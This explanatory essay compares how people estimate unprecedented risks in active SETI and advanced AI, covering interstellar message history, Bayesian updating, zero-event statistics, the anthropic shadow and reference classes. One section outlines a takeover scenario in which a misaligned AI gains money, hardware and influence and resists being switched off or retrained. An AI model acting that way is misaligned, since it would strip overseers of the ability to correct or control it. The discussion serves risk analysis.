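# Reasoning about catastrophes with no precedent, in AI risk and active SETI

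## The two disputes and the catastrophes they concern

Active SETI is the practice of deliberately sending signals to possible extraterrestrial civilisations. Its parent field, SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), involves only listening. Since 1960, astronomers have pointed radio telescopes at other stars to look for signals that nature does not produce. Active SETI is also called METI, for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, a term the Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev introduced in *The SETI Paradox*. A small number of messages are now travelling to other stars, and a small community disagrees about whether sending more could be catastrophic for Earth.

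A much larger dispute concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Several companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at most intellectual work. Some researchers think such systems could escape human control and end human history. Others think this is unlikely, or that worrying about it distracts from the harm AI already does.

Both disputes concern an unprecedented hazard, meaning a possible catastrophe of a kind that nobody has ever observed, so nobody can count how often it happens. The impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid is rare but not unprecedented in this sense, because although no human has lived through one, geologists can date the craters and work out a rate. There is no similar record of alien civilisations ruining younger ones, or of machines overpowering their makers. People therefore have to estimate either danger by analogy, by estimating a chain of steps, or by asking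 experts to judge. Because the worst outcome in each case is an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects), people cannot wait to learn from the first few cases.

### What people have sent

In November 1962 a Soviet radar station in Crimea sent the Russian word for "peace" towards Venus in Morse code, followed by "Lenin" and "USSR". The echo came back about four and a half minutes later. *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II* (Williams, 2026) describes the transmission as mainly a test of the radar, though many scientists then still thought Venus might be habitable.

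Astronomers including Frank Drake and Carl Sagan sent the first message to the stars from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico on 16 November 1974. The three-minute transmission encoded a picture in 1,679 bits and was aimed at M13, a star cluster some 24,000 light-years away. In 1999 Zaitsev and his colleagues used the planetary radar at Evpatoria in Crimea to send Cosmic Call, which carried a small encyclopedia of 370,967 bits, to four Sun-like stars. The sessions totaled sixteen hours and, by Zaitsev's figures in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, transmitted about a hundred times the energy of the Arecibo message. The Teen Age Message, which included theremin music, followed in 2001, and a second Cosmic Call in 2003.

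Zaitsev counted these four as the only interstellar messages in history, but he missed at least one. In August 1983 the Japanese astronomers Masaki Morimoto and Hisashi Hirabayashi used a dish at Stanford University to send thirteen pictures to the star Altair. The comics magazine *Weekly Shonen Jump* helped produce them for its fifteenth anniversary. *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* (Williams, 2026) describes the contents, which range from prime numbers and DNA to the evolution of animals and end with the word "toast" and the chemical formula for alcohol.

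The list has grown longer and odder since 2003. In 2008 NASA beamed a Beatles song at the star Polaris, and a snack maker sent an advertisement. The most deliberate recent effort came in October 2017, when Douglas Vakoch, the head of METI International, joined a Barcelona music festival in sending messages to a planet of Luyten's Star from a two-megawatt transmitter at Tromsø in Norway. Vakoch explained the design in Scientific American's *New Keys to Help Extraterrestrials Unlock Our Messages*. He thought earlier messages risked coming across as a jumble because they had tried to cover everything. His team taught only counting, arithmetic, some trigonometry and the nature of radio waves, and used the signal itself to demonstrate each idea where it could. They sent the lesson three times on each of three days, so that a recipient could compare the copies and use the majority version wherever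 they differed.

| Message | Sent | Target | Distance (light-years) | Arrival | Earliest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 1974 | Star cluster M13 | about 24,000 | around the year 26,000 | around the year 50,000 |
| Message to Altair | 1983 | Altair | 16.7 | 2000 | 2017 |
| Cosmic Call 1 | 1999 | Four Sun-like stars | 52–71 | 2051–2069 | 2103 |
| Teen Age Message | 2001 | Six Sun-like stars | 46–69 | 2047–2070 | 2093 |
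| Cosmic Call 2 | 2003 | Five Sun-like stars | 33–46 | 2036–2049 | 2069 |
| Sónar Calling GJ 273b | 2017 | Luyten's Star | 12.4 | 2030 | 2042 |

The last column assumes that someone replies immediately by radio. Of the messages in the table, only the one to Altair was sent long enough ago for a reply to have reached Earth.

### Who wants to send and who objects

Zaitsev's main argument is that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, every search is pointless, so somebody has to transmit first. A later essay, *Rationale for METI* (Zaitsev, 2011), goes further and claims that a civilisation which forbids itself to transmit risks dying out from apathy. Zaitsev contrasts alien invasion, which he calls a mythical threat, with two threats he calls real: this apathy, and defencelessness against asteroids, since astronomers track asteroids with the same radars that send messages. The asteroid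 threat is real, but it is a reason to oppose only a ban that covers radar as well as messages. Zaitsev took the threat of apathy from a suggestion the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner made in the 1960s, and there is no observed case of it, just as there is none of alien invasion.

According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), Vakoch sees sending a message as a test of the hypothesis that an intentional signal will draw a reply. He also thinks it is too late to hide, because decades of leakage (radio and radar emissions that escape into space but were not intended for aliens) have already revealed Earth's presence. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute agrees that it is too late. Their critics answer that the leakage is too faint to matter.

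Soon after the Arecibo message, the radio astronomer and Nobel laureate Martin Ryle called for a ban on further transmissions. In October 2006, the SETI committee of an international astronautics congress in Valencia passed a resolution that allowed people to transmit without international consultation. Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* (2017) reports that two senior members resigned in protest: Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat, and John Billingham, who had led NASA's search. Billingham later called for a moratorium. In *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, Billingham and Benford (2011) wanted it to last until an international consensus emerged. They recommended that astronomers go on listening meanwhile, which they thought carried no innate risk.

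John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, is harsher. In *Reviewing METI*, Gertz (2016) saw the matter as newly urgent because more groups had announced plans to start transmitting. He has compared people who send messages to "someone who cultures and releases anthrax", and wants governments to prohibit deliberate signals to other stars stronger than a television broadcast. But he does not claim to know that aliens are hostile. He told Nautilus that they might simply want to trade, but that he worries about what they could do if they did not.

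The physicist Stephen Hawking, who likened contact to the arrival of Columbus, is the best-known opponent of active SETI, but not all opponents share his reasons. The astronomer and novelist David Brin, in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, calls Hawking's picture of aliens who come to plunder Earth far-fetched. He objects instead to the procedure, because a small group is taking an irreversible step on everybody's behalf without consulting anybody. A person can therefore oppose sending messages while thinking disaster unlikely.

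*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) names the underlying attitudes. "Precautionary malevolence" is the assumption that contact would probably do net harm, which fits a moratorium, and "assumed benevolence" is the assumption that messaging would probably do net good. The paper proposes "preliminary neutrality", which means continuing both listening and sending until one of them succeeds.

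### The sequence that opponents of sending fear

No message does harm by leaving Earth. For a catastrophe to follow, five things must happen in turn.

1. An ETI exists. The abbreviation stands here for any alien civilisation able to detect or send signals. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, make this the condition for everything else: with no such civilisation in the galaxy, transmitting can do neither harm nor good. Planets are plentiful, but half a century of searching has turned up nobody.
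2. The ETI detects the signal. It needs a large enough antenna, pointing at the Sun and tuned to the right frequency, during the minutes or hours in which the message sweeps past.
3. It responds. It could also ignore the message, fail to recognise it as one, or keep quiet for fear of somebody else.
4. The response can reach Earth or affect it. Distance is a serious obstacle here. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, would need tens of thousands of years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Brin replies that an older civilisation need not travel in person, and cites calculations in which probes that copy themselves reach every star in the Milky Way within about three million years. Information travels at the speed of light, and science fiction has long imagined messages that do damage by themselves, for instance with instructions for building a pathogen.
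5. The response does harm, through hostility, through indifference, or as a side effect that nobody intended.

If any step fails, the catastrophe does not happen. But the hoped-for benefits of contact depend on most of the same steps. Drake expected aliens to send us libraries of useful knowledge, which they could do only if they existed, heard us and answered. So an argument that nobody is out there, or that nobody could detect the signal, weakens the case for hope as well as the case for fear. The two sides disagree only about what the ETI can and would do next.

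Opponents of sending also have to show that the message carries marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what would exist without it. If a dangerous ETI detected Earth's military radars in the 1970s, the whole sequence may already be under way, and a message sent in 2017 changed little. Vakoch and Shostak rely on this reasoning when they argue that it is too late to hide.

### The sequence in the AI dispute

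The fear about AI breaks down in a similar way. The pairing is a device for comparison and comes from neither camp.

1. Developers build very capable systems, better than people at planning, research, programming and persuasion. In late 2026 they are part of the way there. The strongest models work for long stretches as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They are less reliable on open-ended work, where nobody can easily check the result.
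2. A system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. The usual name for this is misaligned AI. Developers do not write a model's aims down line by line. They train it, which means adjusting it over and over until its behaviour scores well, and a model may learn to score well without learning what the scorer had in mind.
3. The system gains power, in the form of money, computing hardware, access to other machines or influence over people. It need not want power for its own sake, since more resources and fewer interruptions help with nearly any aim.
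4. People cannot correct it. They notice too late, or they find that they can no longer switch it off or retrain it.

If the system's aims leave no room for human interests, the loss could then be permanent.

People who accept some version of this sequence still disagree about what to do. In March 2023 an open letter from scientists, policy analysts and businesspeople proposed a pause on giant AI experiments. Within days the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that a pause was too little and that everyone would die if development went ahead. The leading AI companies continue to build and try to make the systems safe as they go. Some who doubt the sequence expect people to catch misbehaving systems long before step four. Others think the danger lies in human conduct. The historian of science Rebecca Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential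 projection*, points to biased algorithms that already shut people out of homes and jobs, and argues that threats of this kind come from how a society chooses to use its technology.

The two sequences begin differently. Whether an ETI exists does not depend on what people do, and nobody has one to examine. People build AI systems themselves, so they can test each model before building the next and gather evidence at every step except perhaps the last. However, the consequences of a wrong guess would come much sooner with AI. Developers release new models every few months, while a reply from Luyten's Star cannot arrive before 2042.

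### People who took part in both

Some people have worried about both aliens and AI. Hawking warned against attracting the attention of aliens, and he told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In February 2015, Elon Musk signed a statement by scientists and others calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent another message to aliens. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* called his signature intriguing, because he had until then spoken out about AI but said much less about aliens. In his *Time* article, Yudkowsky likened building superhuman AI to encountering an advanced alien civilisation.

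The connection is much older than these statements. Charbonneau describes how scientists, most of them astronomers, discussed how AI might revolutionise or destroy the world at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI in 1971. The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky had already written in 1965 that "profound crises" await any developing civilisation, and one example he gave was a crisis caused by artificial intelligent beings. He and Sagan later wrote that such beings could improve themselves.

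SETI scientists had a professional reason to think about this. At a meeting in 1961 Drake had proposed an equation that estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors, the last of which, *L*, is how long such a civilisation survives. If civilisations tend to destroy themselves soon after they invent radio, there will be few to detect. SETI scientists therefore had to ask what kills a civilisation, and during the Cold War some candidates were obvious. At the same 1971 conference the astronomer James Elliot suggested that the two superpowers explode their combined nuclear arsenals far from Earth, which would signal humanity's existence with a flash of X-rays and also get rid of the weapons.

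Charbonneau concludes from this history that people, knowing nothing about alien societies, project fears about their own societies onto them, and that over the decades these fears came to be treated as forecasts. The astronomer Jason Wright and the anthropologist Michael Oman-Reagan trace some of this projection to novels and films. In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), they point out that science fiction often uses aliens as allegories for relations between human groups, and that scientists grow up on it like everyone else. Vakoch, who is on the other side of the dispute over sending messages, has called the whole debate a cosmic ink blot test.

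Either fear could still be right, and Shklovsky could have been right about machines even if he was projecting. But if astronomers in the 1960s and AI researchers today drew on the same stories and the same experience of the bomb, their shared alarm should count as closer to one opinion than to two independent ones. Hopes deserve the same suspicion. Drake, for example, modelled his expectation of alien libraries on the Renaissance.

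### How evidence should change a probability

Neither hazard has a known frequency, so both disputes are about how much a given piece of evidence should change a person's opinion. The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which an everyday example can illustrate.

A surveyor inspects an old house and wonders whether the roof timbers have rotted. In her experience, one in ten old houses in her town has this problem. This figure is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class. A reference class is the set of past cases she groups the new one with, in this case the town's old houses. The base rate gives her a prior, the probability of a claim before she considers a particular piece of evidence. Written as odds, the prior is 1 to 9, or one rotten roof for every nine sound ones.

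She now holds a damp meter against a beam, and it reads "wet". From past use she knows that the meter reads wet in 80 per cent of rotten roofs and in 20 per cent of sound ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here it is 80/20, or 4. Bayes' rule in odds form then needs one multiplication:

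new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds of rot are 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent. Counting houses gives the same answer. Of 1,000 old houses, 100 have rot and 80 of those read wet, while 900 are sound and 180 of those read wet, so 80 of the 260 wet readings come from rotten roofs. A wet reading therefore makes rot about three times as likely as before, but the roof is still more likely to be sound than rotten.

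If the meter had read "dry", the likelihood ratio would have been 20/80, or one quarter, and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 36, a little under 3 per cent. The absence of a warning sign is therefore evidence too, and it is stronger the more reliably the sign would have appeared if the trouble were there. A broken meter that reads dry in every house has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its readings should change nobody's mind, however many there are. The surveyor may multiply in a second ratio of 4 only if the second reading adds new information, and holding the same meter against the same damp patch adds almost none.

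Every number in this example came from counting roofs. In the disputes over active SETI and AI risk, nobody has such counts for the prior or for either probability in the likelihood ratio. The rule still applies, but the disputants have to argue for each number they put into it.

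## What a record without disasters can show

People have been sending messages to other stars since 1974 and using capable AI systems for several years, and no catastrophe has followed from either. Doctors face the same problem when they give a new drug to a few hundred patients and none of them falls ill. They can learn something from a count of zero, but how much depends on the kind of trials they ran.

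### Two rules for zero events

The older method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. Laplace assumed that before the first trial every value of the risk per trial, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. After *n* trials without a disaster, the probability of a disaster on the next one is then

1/(*n* + 2)

After *n* trials without a disaster, Laplace's rule puts the risk of disaster on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 10 after eight clean trials and 1 in 100 after ninety-eight. The 2 is there because Laplace's starting assumption has the same effect as two imaginary earlier trials, one of which ended in disaster. With no real trials, the formula gives one half, which few people would accept as the risk of a first message to the stars. When *n* is small, the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting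 assumption. Someone who starts from a risk of 1 in 1,000, and holds that opinion as firmly as if a thousand earlier trials had produced one disaster, would move only to 1 in 1,001 after a further clean trial.

The rule of three needs no prior because it gives only how high the risk could be before such a clean record became surprising. If the risk per trial is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. If the risk were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The approximation is poor below about thirty trials, where *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide for small medical trials, uses the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

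| Clean trials | Risk on the next trial (rule of succession) | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 95% |
| 4 | 17% | 53% |
| 16 | 6% | 17% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,500 | 0.07% | 0.2% |

Both rules assume that the trials are alike, independent and have run long enough for any harm to appear. A drug that is safe for adults may harm infants. A hundred doses given to one patient provide less evidence than one dose given to each of a hundred patients. A drug that causes cancer after twenty years will look harmless after two. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. These questions are hard to answer for anyone who cites the safety record of interstellar messages.

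### How many messages have finished their journey

*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* supports its neutral policy partly by citing the lack of any response to the "handful of METI attempts that could have succeeded by now". Readers can check the size of that handful in the table below, which adds three messages sent between 2008 and 2013 to the earlier table and gives only the nearest target of each message. Since step four of the feared sequence may need something to travel here physically, the last column gives the date a probe could arrive if it left as soon as the message reached the star. The assumed speed is a tenth of the speed of light, well over a thousand times faster than Voyager 1.

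| Message | Sent | Nearest target (light-years) | Reaches target | Earliest radio reply | Earliest probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to Altair | 1983 | Altair (16.7) | 2000 | 2017 | about 2170 |
| RuBisCo Stars | 2009 | Teegarden's Star (12.5) | 2022 | 2034 | about 2150 |
| Sónar Calling GJ 273b | 2017 | Luyten's Star (12.4) | 2030 | 2042 | about 2150 |
| Lone Signal | 2013 | Gliese 526 (17.6) | 2031 | 2048 | about 2210 |
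| A Message From Earth | 2008 | Gliese 581 (20.3) | 2029 | 2049 | about 2230 |
| Cosmic Call 2 | 2003 | Gliese 49 (32.8) | 2036 | 2069 | about 2360 |
| Teen Age Message | 2001 | 47 Ursae Majoris (45.9) | 2047 | 2093 | about 2510 |
| Cosmic Call 1 | 1999 | Gliese 777 (51.8) | 2051 | 2103 | about 2570 |
| Arecibo message | 1974 | M13 (about 24,000) | about 26,000 | about 50,000 | about 266,000 |

So only one message counts as a clean trial, which puts the upper bound on the risk per message at 95 per cent. A generous count might add one or two more messages, such as an art project that broadcast briefly in 1986, but even with three clean trials the bound is 63 per cent. Counting all sixteen transmitting sessions in Zaitsev's list would lower it to 17 per cent, but none of those signals has reached its star yet.

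The message to Altair, the only finished trial, was a poor test. Zaitsev wanted targets between 4 and 7 billion years old, preferably like the Sun, and Altair is a hot star far younger than that. Hardly anyone has listened for a reply. In a Japanese conference abstract, Narusawa, Murata and colleagues (2025) describe pointing a 64-metre dish at Altair for one hour on 22 August 2023, switching every five minutes between the star and a patch of sky one degree away. They found nothing in one frequency band and two strong signals in the other. They could not identify the source but think both signals may be human-made. An attack would be easier to notice than a faint reply, and none has happened, but only an attack by radio would have had time to reach Earth.

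The messages also differ in how easily they could be detected. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that a listener with a square kilometre of antenna could detect Lone Signal's transmission from about 1.5 light-years away, but its target is more than ten times as far. If nothing happens after 2048, that silence will therefore be almost no evidence that messaging is safe. They also think that serious messaging would mean transmitting for hundreds or thousands of years. If somebody builds a transmitter for that purpose, the weak messages of the past will not be evidence that it is safe. The messages may not be independent tests either. If a single old civilisation has spread through this part of the galaxy, messages to nine different stars all test how that one civilisation behaves.

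The next round trips to finish will be accidental. NASA's commands to its distant spacecraft travel on past them, and *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2023) identifies the stars they will reach. A reply to the signals sent to Pioneer 10 could arrive as early as 2029, and one to Voyager 2's in 2033. Pioneer 10's signals will have reached 222 stars by 2313. If none of them replied, the upper bound would fall to about 1.4 per cent per star, but replies from the farthest stars would not arrive until the 2600s.

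For now, active SETI's disaster-free record should change hardly anyone's view of the risk, because a lack of finished trials leaves people with whatever prior they had. The record gives Vakoch's side almost no reassurance and Gertz's side no reason for alarm.

### The same count for AI

AI trials finish much sooner than those in active SETI. A new model reaches millions of people within weeks, and any catastrophe it caused would probably show within months or years. ChatGPT, which brought such systems into wide use, appeared in November 2022. If each year counts as a trial, there have been four without a catastrophe, which puts an upper bound of 53 per cent on the yearly risk. There have been billions of trials if each conversation counts as one, and the upper bound on the risk per conversation is then tiny.

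The choice of unit looks decisive, but over a long enough stretch it makes little difference. Under Laplace's assumption, the chance that the next *m* trials are all clean, after *n* clean ones, is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For a future stretch as long as the record, *m* equals *n*. The chance that it will also be clean is 5/9 if we count the four years, and almost exactly one half if we count conversations. Either way, the formula gives a nearly even chance of catastrophe over that period. Nobody should believe that figure, since the formula would give the same one for any four-year-old product. The calculation does show that four clean years are weak evidence on their own, and that confidence about the next four has to come from knowledge of how the systems work. Billions of conversations are not independent trials of a model's aims, because every copy of the model has the same training.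 One trial per model would be a more accurate count, and one per training method might be more accurate still.

The absence of disasters so far is evidence that systems like those already in wide use will not end human history if people go on using them as they do now. Few people in the dispute think they will. They disagree about whether the record is also evidence about later systems. Someone who expects AI to improve in small steps can treat each model as a slightly altered version of the last, so that the clean record is still evidence about the next model, though weaker. Someone who fears later systems can answer that the present ones have had no opportunity to do what is feared. If a system could not hold on to power against human resistance, its good behaviour cannot show what it would do if it could.

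This answer seems right, but it only shows that the clean record is irrelevant to much more capable systems. It gives no reason to think the risk from them is high. The person who expects small steps can also fairly reply that if the danger grows with capability, smaller failures should come before a catastrophe, and people can look for them, including by experimenting on current models.

A record without disasters is therefore weak evidence in both fields, though for different reasons. In active SETI, people could send much the same message repeatedly, but each trial takes decades to finish. AI trials finish quickly, but developers keep changing the systems being tested.

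### Trials that nature has run

When people have run few trials, similar events have sometimes happened many more times in nature. The best-known case concerns particle colliders, machines that smash atomic nuclei or their constituents together at great speed. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating near New York, the physicist Robert Jaffe and three colleagues examined three fears about it in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A collision might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might tip the vacuum of space into a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

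Nobody had run RHIC before, but cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking matter for billions of years. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by the safety group for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, used the same fact to assess that larger collider. Some cosmic rays hit the atmosphere with more energy than any collision in the LHC, and the Earth, the Sun and the other stars still exist. Each of these past collisions counts as a trial, so *n* is enormous and the rule of three gives a tiny upper limit on the chance of disaster per collision.

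It is harder to show that cosmic-ray collisions are like those in a collider. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, the products keep moving fast and may fly straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be nearly at rest, and the Earth's gravity could hold them. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how physicists repaired the safety argument for strangelets. They counted collisions between cosmic rays in open space, because magnetic fields would slow the products and newborn stars would absorb them, and the stars have survived.

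The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano looked for astronomical bodies dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on how a court might judge the danger, neutron stars were helpful but not conclusive, because their magnetic fields may slow incoming cosmic rays below the energy of the LHC. White dwarfs, the dense remains of ordinary stars, are less dense than neutron stars, and many also have strong magnetic fields, so only some of them count as evidence. Giddings and Mangano still concluded that there was no significant risk. But they needed a lot of physics to find natural collisions comparable to the LHC's, and a mistake in that physics would undo the reassurance.

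Neither AI risk nor active SETI has a natural record nearly this good. The closest for active SETI is the Earth's atmosphere. Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that oxygen built up in it about 2.4 billion years ago and changed the planet's spectrum in a way a distant astronomer could see. Any nearby civilisation that destroys living planets on sight has had plenty of time to destroy this one. The Earth's survival is some evidence against such civilisations, but not against those that would react only to technology or only to a message. AI has no counterpart, because AI systems do not occur in nature.

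### The anthropic shadow

Every record of this kind is also subject to an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. If a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to count the trials. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this bias leads people to underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that kill all observers. The "anthropic shadow" is their name for the histories that nobody could have lived to see.

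The geological record of a planet where life has survived can understate the risk of disasters that life rarely survives. Suppose that in each long period a supervolcano has a 1 in 2 chance of erupting, and that life has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving an eruption. Of 100 planets, 50 have an eruption, and life survives on 5 of those. Life also survives on the 50 planets without an eruption, so only 5 of the 55 surviving planets, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. If life never survived an eruption, the survivors would find no past eruptions, whatever the true rate.

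Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already tried to get round this problem. They began with the other planets, whose destruction would not have stopped anyone from observing it. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. This does not help with vacuum decay, which would arrive at the speed of light and give no warning, so for that they used the date when the Earth formed. If decay were common, most regions of space would not last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculate, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. Since the RHIC review had estimated that natural collisions were at least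 a thousand times as common as artificial ones, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

The physicist Adrian Kent argues in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the reasoning fails for most catastrophes. If a danger can destroy a planet only after it has formed, and strikes at a constant rate, then a planet that formed late is as likely as one that formed early to last long enough for observers to appear. The planet's formation date is therefore no evidence about the danger. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would prevent planets from forming. Kent also doubts the factor of a thousand, which falls to ten on cautious assumptions, and denies that a risk of one in a trillion is reassuring when it threatens everyone alive and everyone who might live later.

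Tegmark and Bostrom's list of dangers includes a hostile race of robots that colonises space, which bears on both disputes. They class it with asteroids, as a danger unrelated to human activity. Kent replies that such robots would be more likely to target planets that already exist than to wait for ages where one might form, so the Earth's age can't be used to estimate the risk from them. Even if the bound held for robots, it would not cover a disaster caused by an AI built on Earth or an attack provoked by a message. Both would be of human origin, and Tegmark and Bostrom say that the bound does not in general apply to such disasters, including those that become possible only after people develop a technology.

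The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was never much of a problem to get round. He accepts the sum that leads to 5.5 but thinks it answers the wrong question. It starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will find, whereas survivors know what they have found and want the chance. For them the calculation runs the other way. If the chance of an eruption per period is *P* and the chance of surviving one is *q*, the probability of finding *k* eruptions in *n* periods, none of them fatal, is

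(number of ways to place *k* eruptions in *n* periods) × *P*ᵏ(1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *q*ᵏ

The last factor, *qᵏ*, does not contain *P*, so it is the same for every theory about how common eruptions are. It therefore cancels out of the likelihood ratio, leaving the ordinary calculation for a biased coin. If the record is long enough, survivors who find eruptions in one period out of eleven should conclude that the chance of an eruption in any one period is about one in eleven.

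An example shows why the factor of 5.5 disappears. Suppose nine eruptions occur in 100 periods, and compare an eruption chance of 1 in 2 per period with one 5.5 times lower, 1 in 11. If the survivors take their survival as given, the nine eruptions favour the higher chance by a factor of about 200,000, which is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. But life would almost never last 100 periods if the chance were 1 in 2, so survival itself favours the lower chance by a factor of about 10²². Combined, the evidence favours the lower chance by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Thomas accuses believers in the shadow of leaving out the larger factor, the one from survival.

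They might answer that people cannot justifiably use that factor, because people could only have found a record without a fatal eruption. Thomas responds by comparing Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars, where no eruption can reach her. Jill would still be alive to read about a fatal eruption in the Earth's geological record, so nobody denies that she can learn from its absence. Jack knows everything about the Earth that Jill knows. The only difference is which of the two people he is, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

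This seems to be the better argument, but it is not quite conclusive. It assumes that people should match their confidence to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. Philosophers who study such cases disagree about that, and Thomas expects the point to be controversial.

If he is right, our long survival is good evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. Our species is about 200,000 years old. With an extinction risk of 7 in 100,000 a year, it would have had roughly one chance in a million of lasting this long, and we may take that at face value as evidence that the risk was lower. Our survival is also good evidence that the risk of an unprovoked alien attack is low. If the anthropic shadow is real, survival is much weaker evidence about both risks.

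Whether the anthropic shadow is real matters much less for messages and for AI, because the record is so thin. Someone who believed in the shadow and threw out the one finished message and the four years of chatbots would lose very little evidence. Under Thomas's argument, though, someone who fears AI cannot dismiss the quiet years by saying that nobody would be around to notice a catastrophe, and has to argue instead that present systems are unlike future ones. The shadow, real or not, covers only disasters that leave no observers. If an AI system had tried to seize power and killed thousands before people stopped it, there would be witnesses, so both sides can count the absence of any such event as ordinary evidence.

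## Choosing a reference class

People in both disputes have few cases with known outcomes, so they borrow cases from elsewhere, such as past inventions, extinct animals, wars between nations and earlier scares. The surveyor in the first section could easily choose a reference class because the old houses in her town were an obvious group to count. Neither a message to another star nor an AI system more capable than its makers belongs to an obvious group.

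The logician John Venn used made-up figures in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) to illustrate what philosophers call the reference class problem. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, yet they lead to opposite advice for John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is deciding whether to go. Every case has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, often with different frequencies. Counting more carefully within any of these classes will not show which one to use.

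In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects everyone, not only people who think that probabilities are frequencies. Someone who treats a probability as a personal degree of belief can pick any number, but for it to be a sensible guide to action she has to base it on something, and that means choosing between reference classes again.

The usual advice is to take the narrowest class that still has enough cases. For Smith that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. For an unprecedented hazard the narrowest class is empty, so people have to widen it, and can do so in many directions. An insurer with a million policies can test which way of grouping customers predicts claims best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statisticians can use such tests to reduce the problem across many predictions,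 but cannot solve it for an individual case. Humanity's first encounter with an alien civilisation would be such a case.

### When the outside view works

A forecast can be based on the record of similar cases (the outside view) or on the details of the case at hand (the inside view). *Inside outside view*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, describes an experiment in which students who pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

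Builders make the same mistake with much larger sums, because a planner who estimates the cost of a railway step by step tends to leave out unexpected strikes, bad ground and design changes. According to You On AI's *Reference Class Forecasting*, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, devised a remedy that the British government adopted. The forecaster looks at how far similar finished projects went over budget and corrects the new estimate to match. If one in five past railways had cost at least 60 per cent more than planned, a government willing to accept a one-in-five chance of running short would add 60 per cent to its budget.

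This works because many railways have been finished, their costs are on record, and the causes of the old overruns still exist. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo thought the outside view was much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate, if people apply both with equal skill. The economist Robin Hanson wants to extend the outside view to forecasts about the distant future. Yudkowsky objects that it works only when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other. Otherwise, each side answers the other with whichever reference class suits its own view, which he calls "reference class tennis".

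Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, accepts part of this objection but still uses reference classes. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work.) He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of their frequencies still shows what range is reasonable. Comparing classes also shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. This last benefit seems the most secure, because it doesn't require agreement on the right class.

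### The rival classes side by side

Freitas-Groff gathered figures for several classes that superhuman AI might belong to, and averaged the different ways of counting within each. The table shows his fifty-year figures for three of these classes. The data available for messages to aliens are rougher. The other percentages in the table are only illustrations, calculated by applying Laplace's rule to lists of an assumed length.

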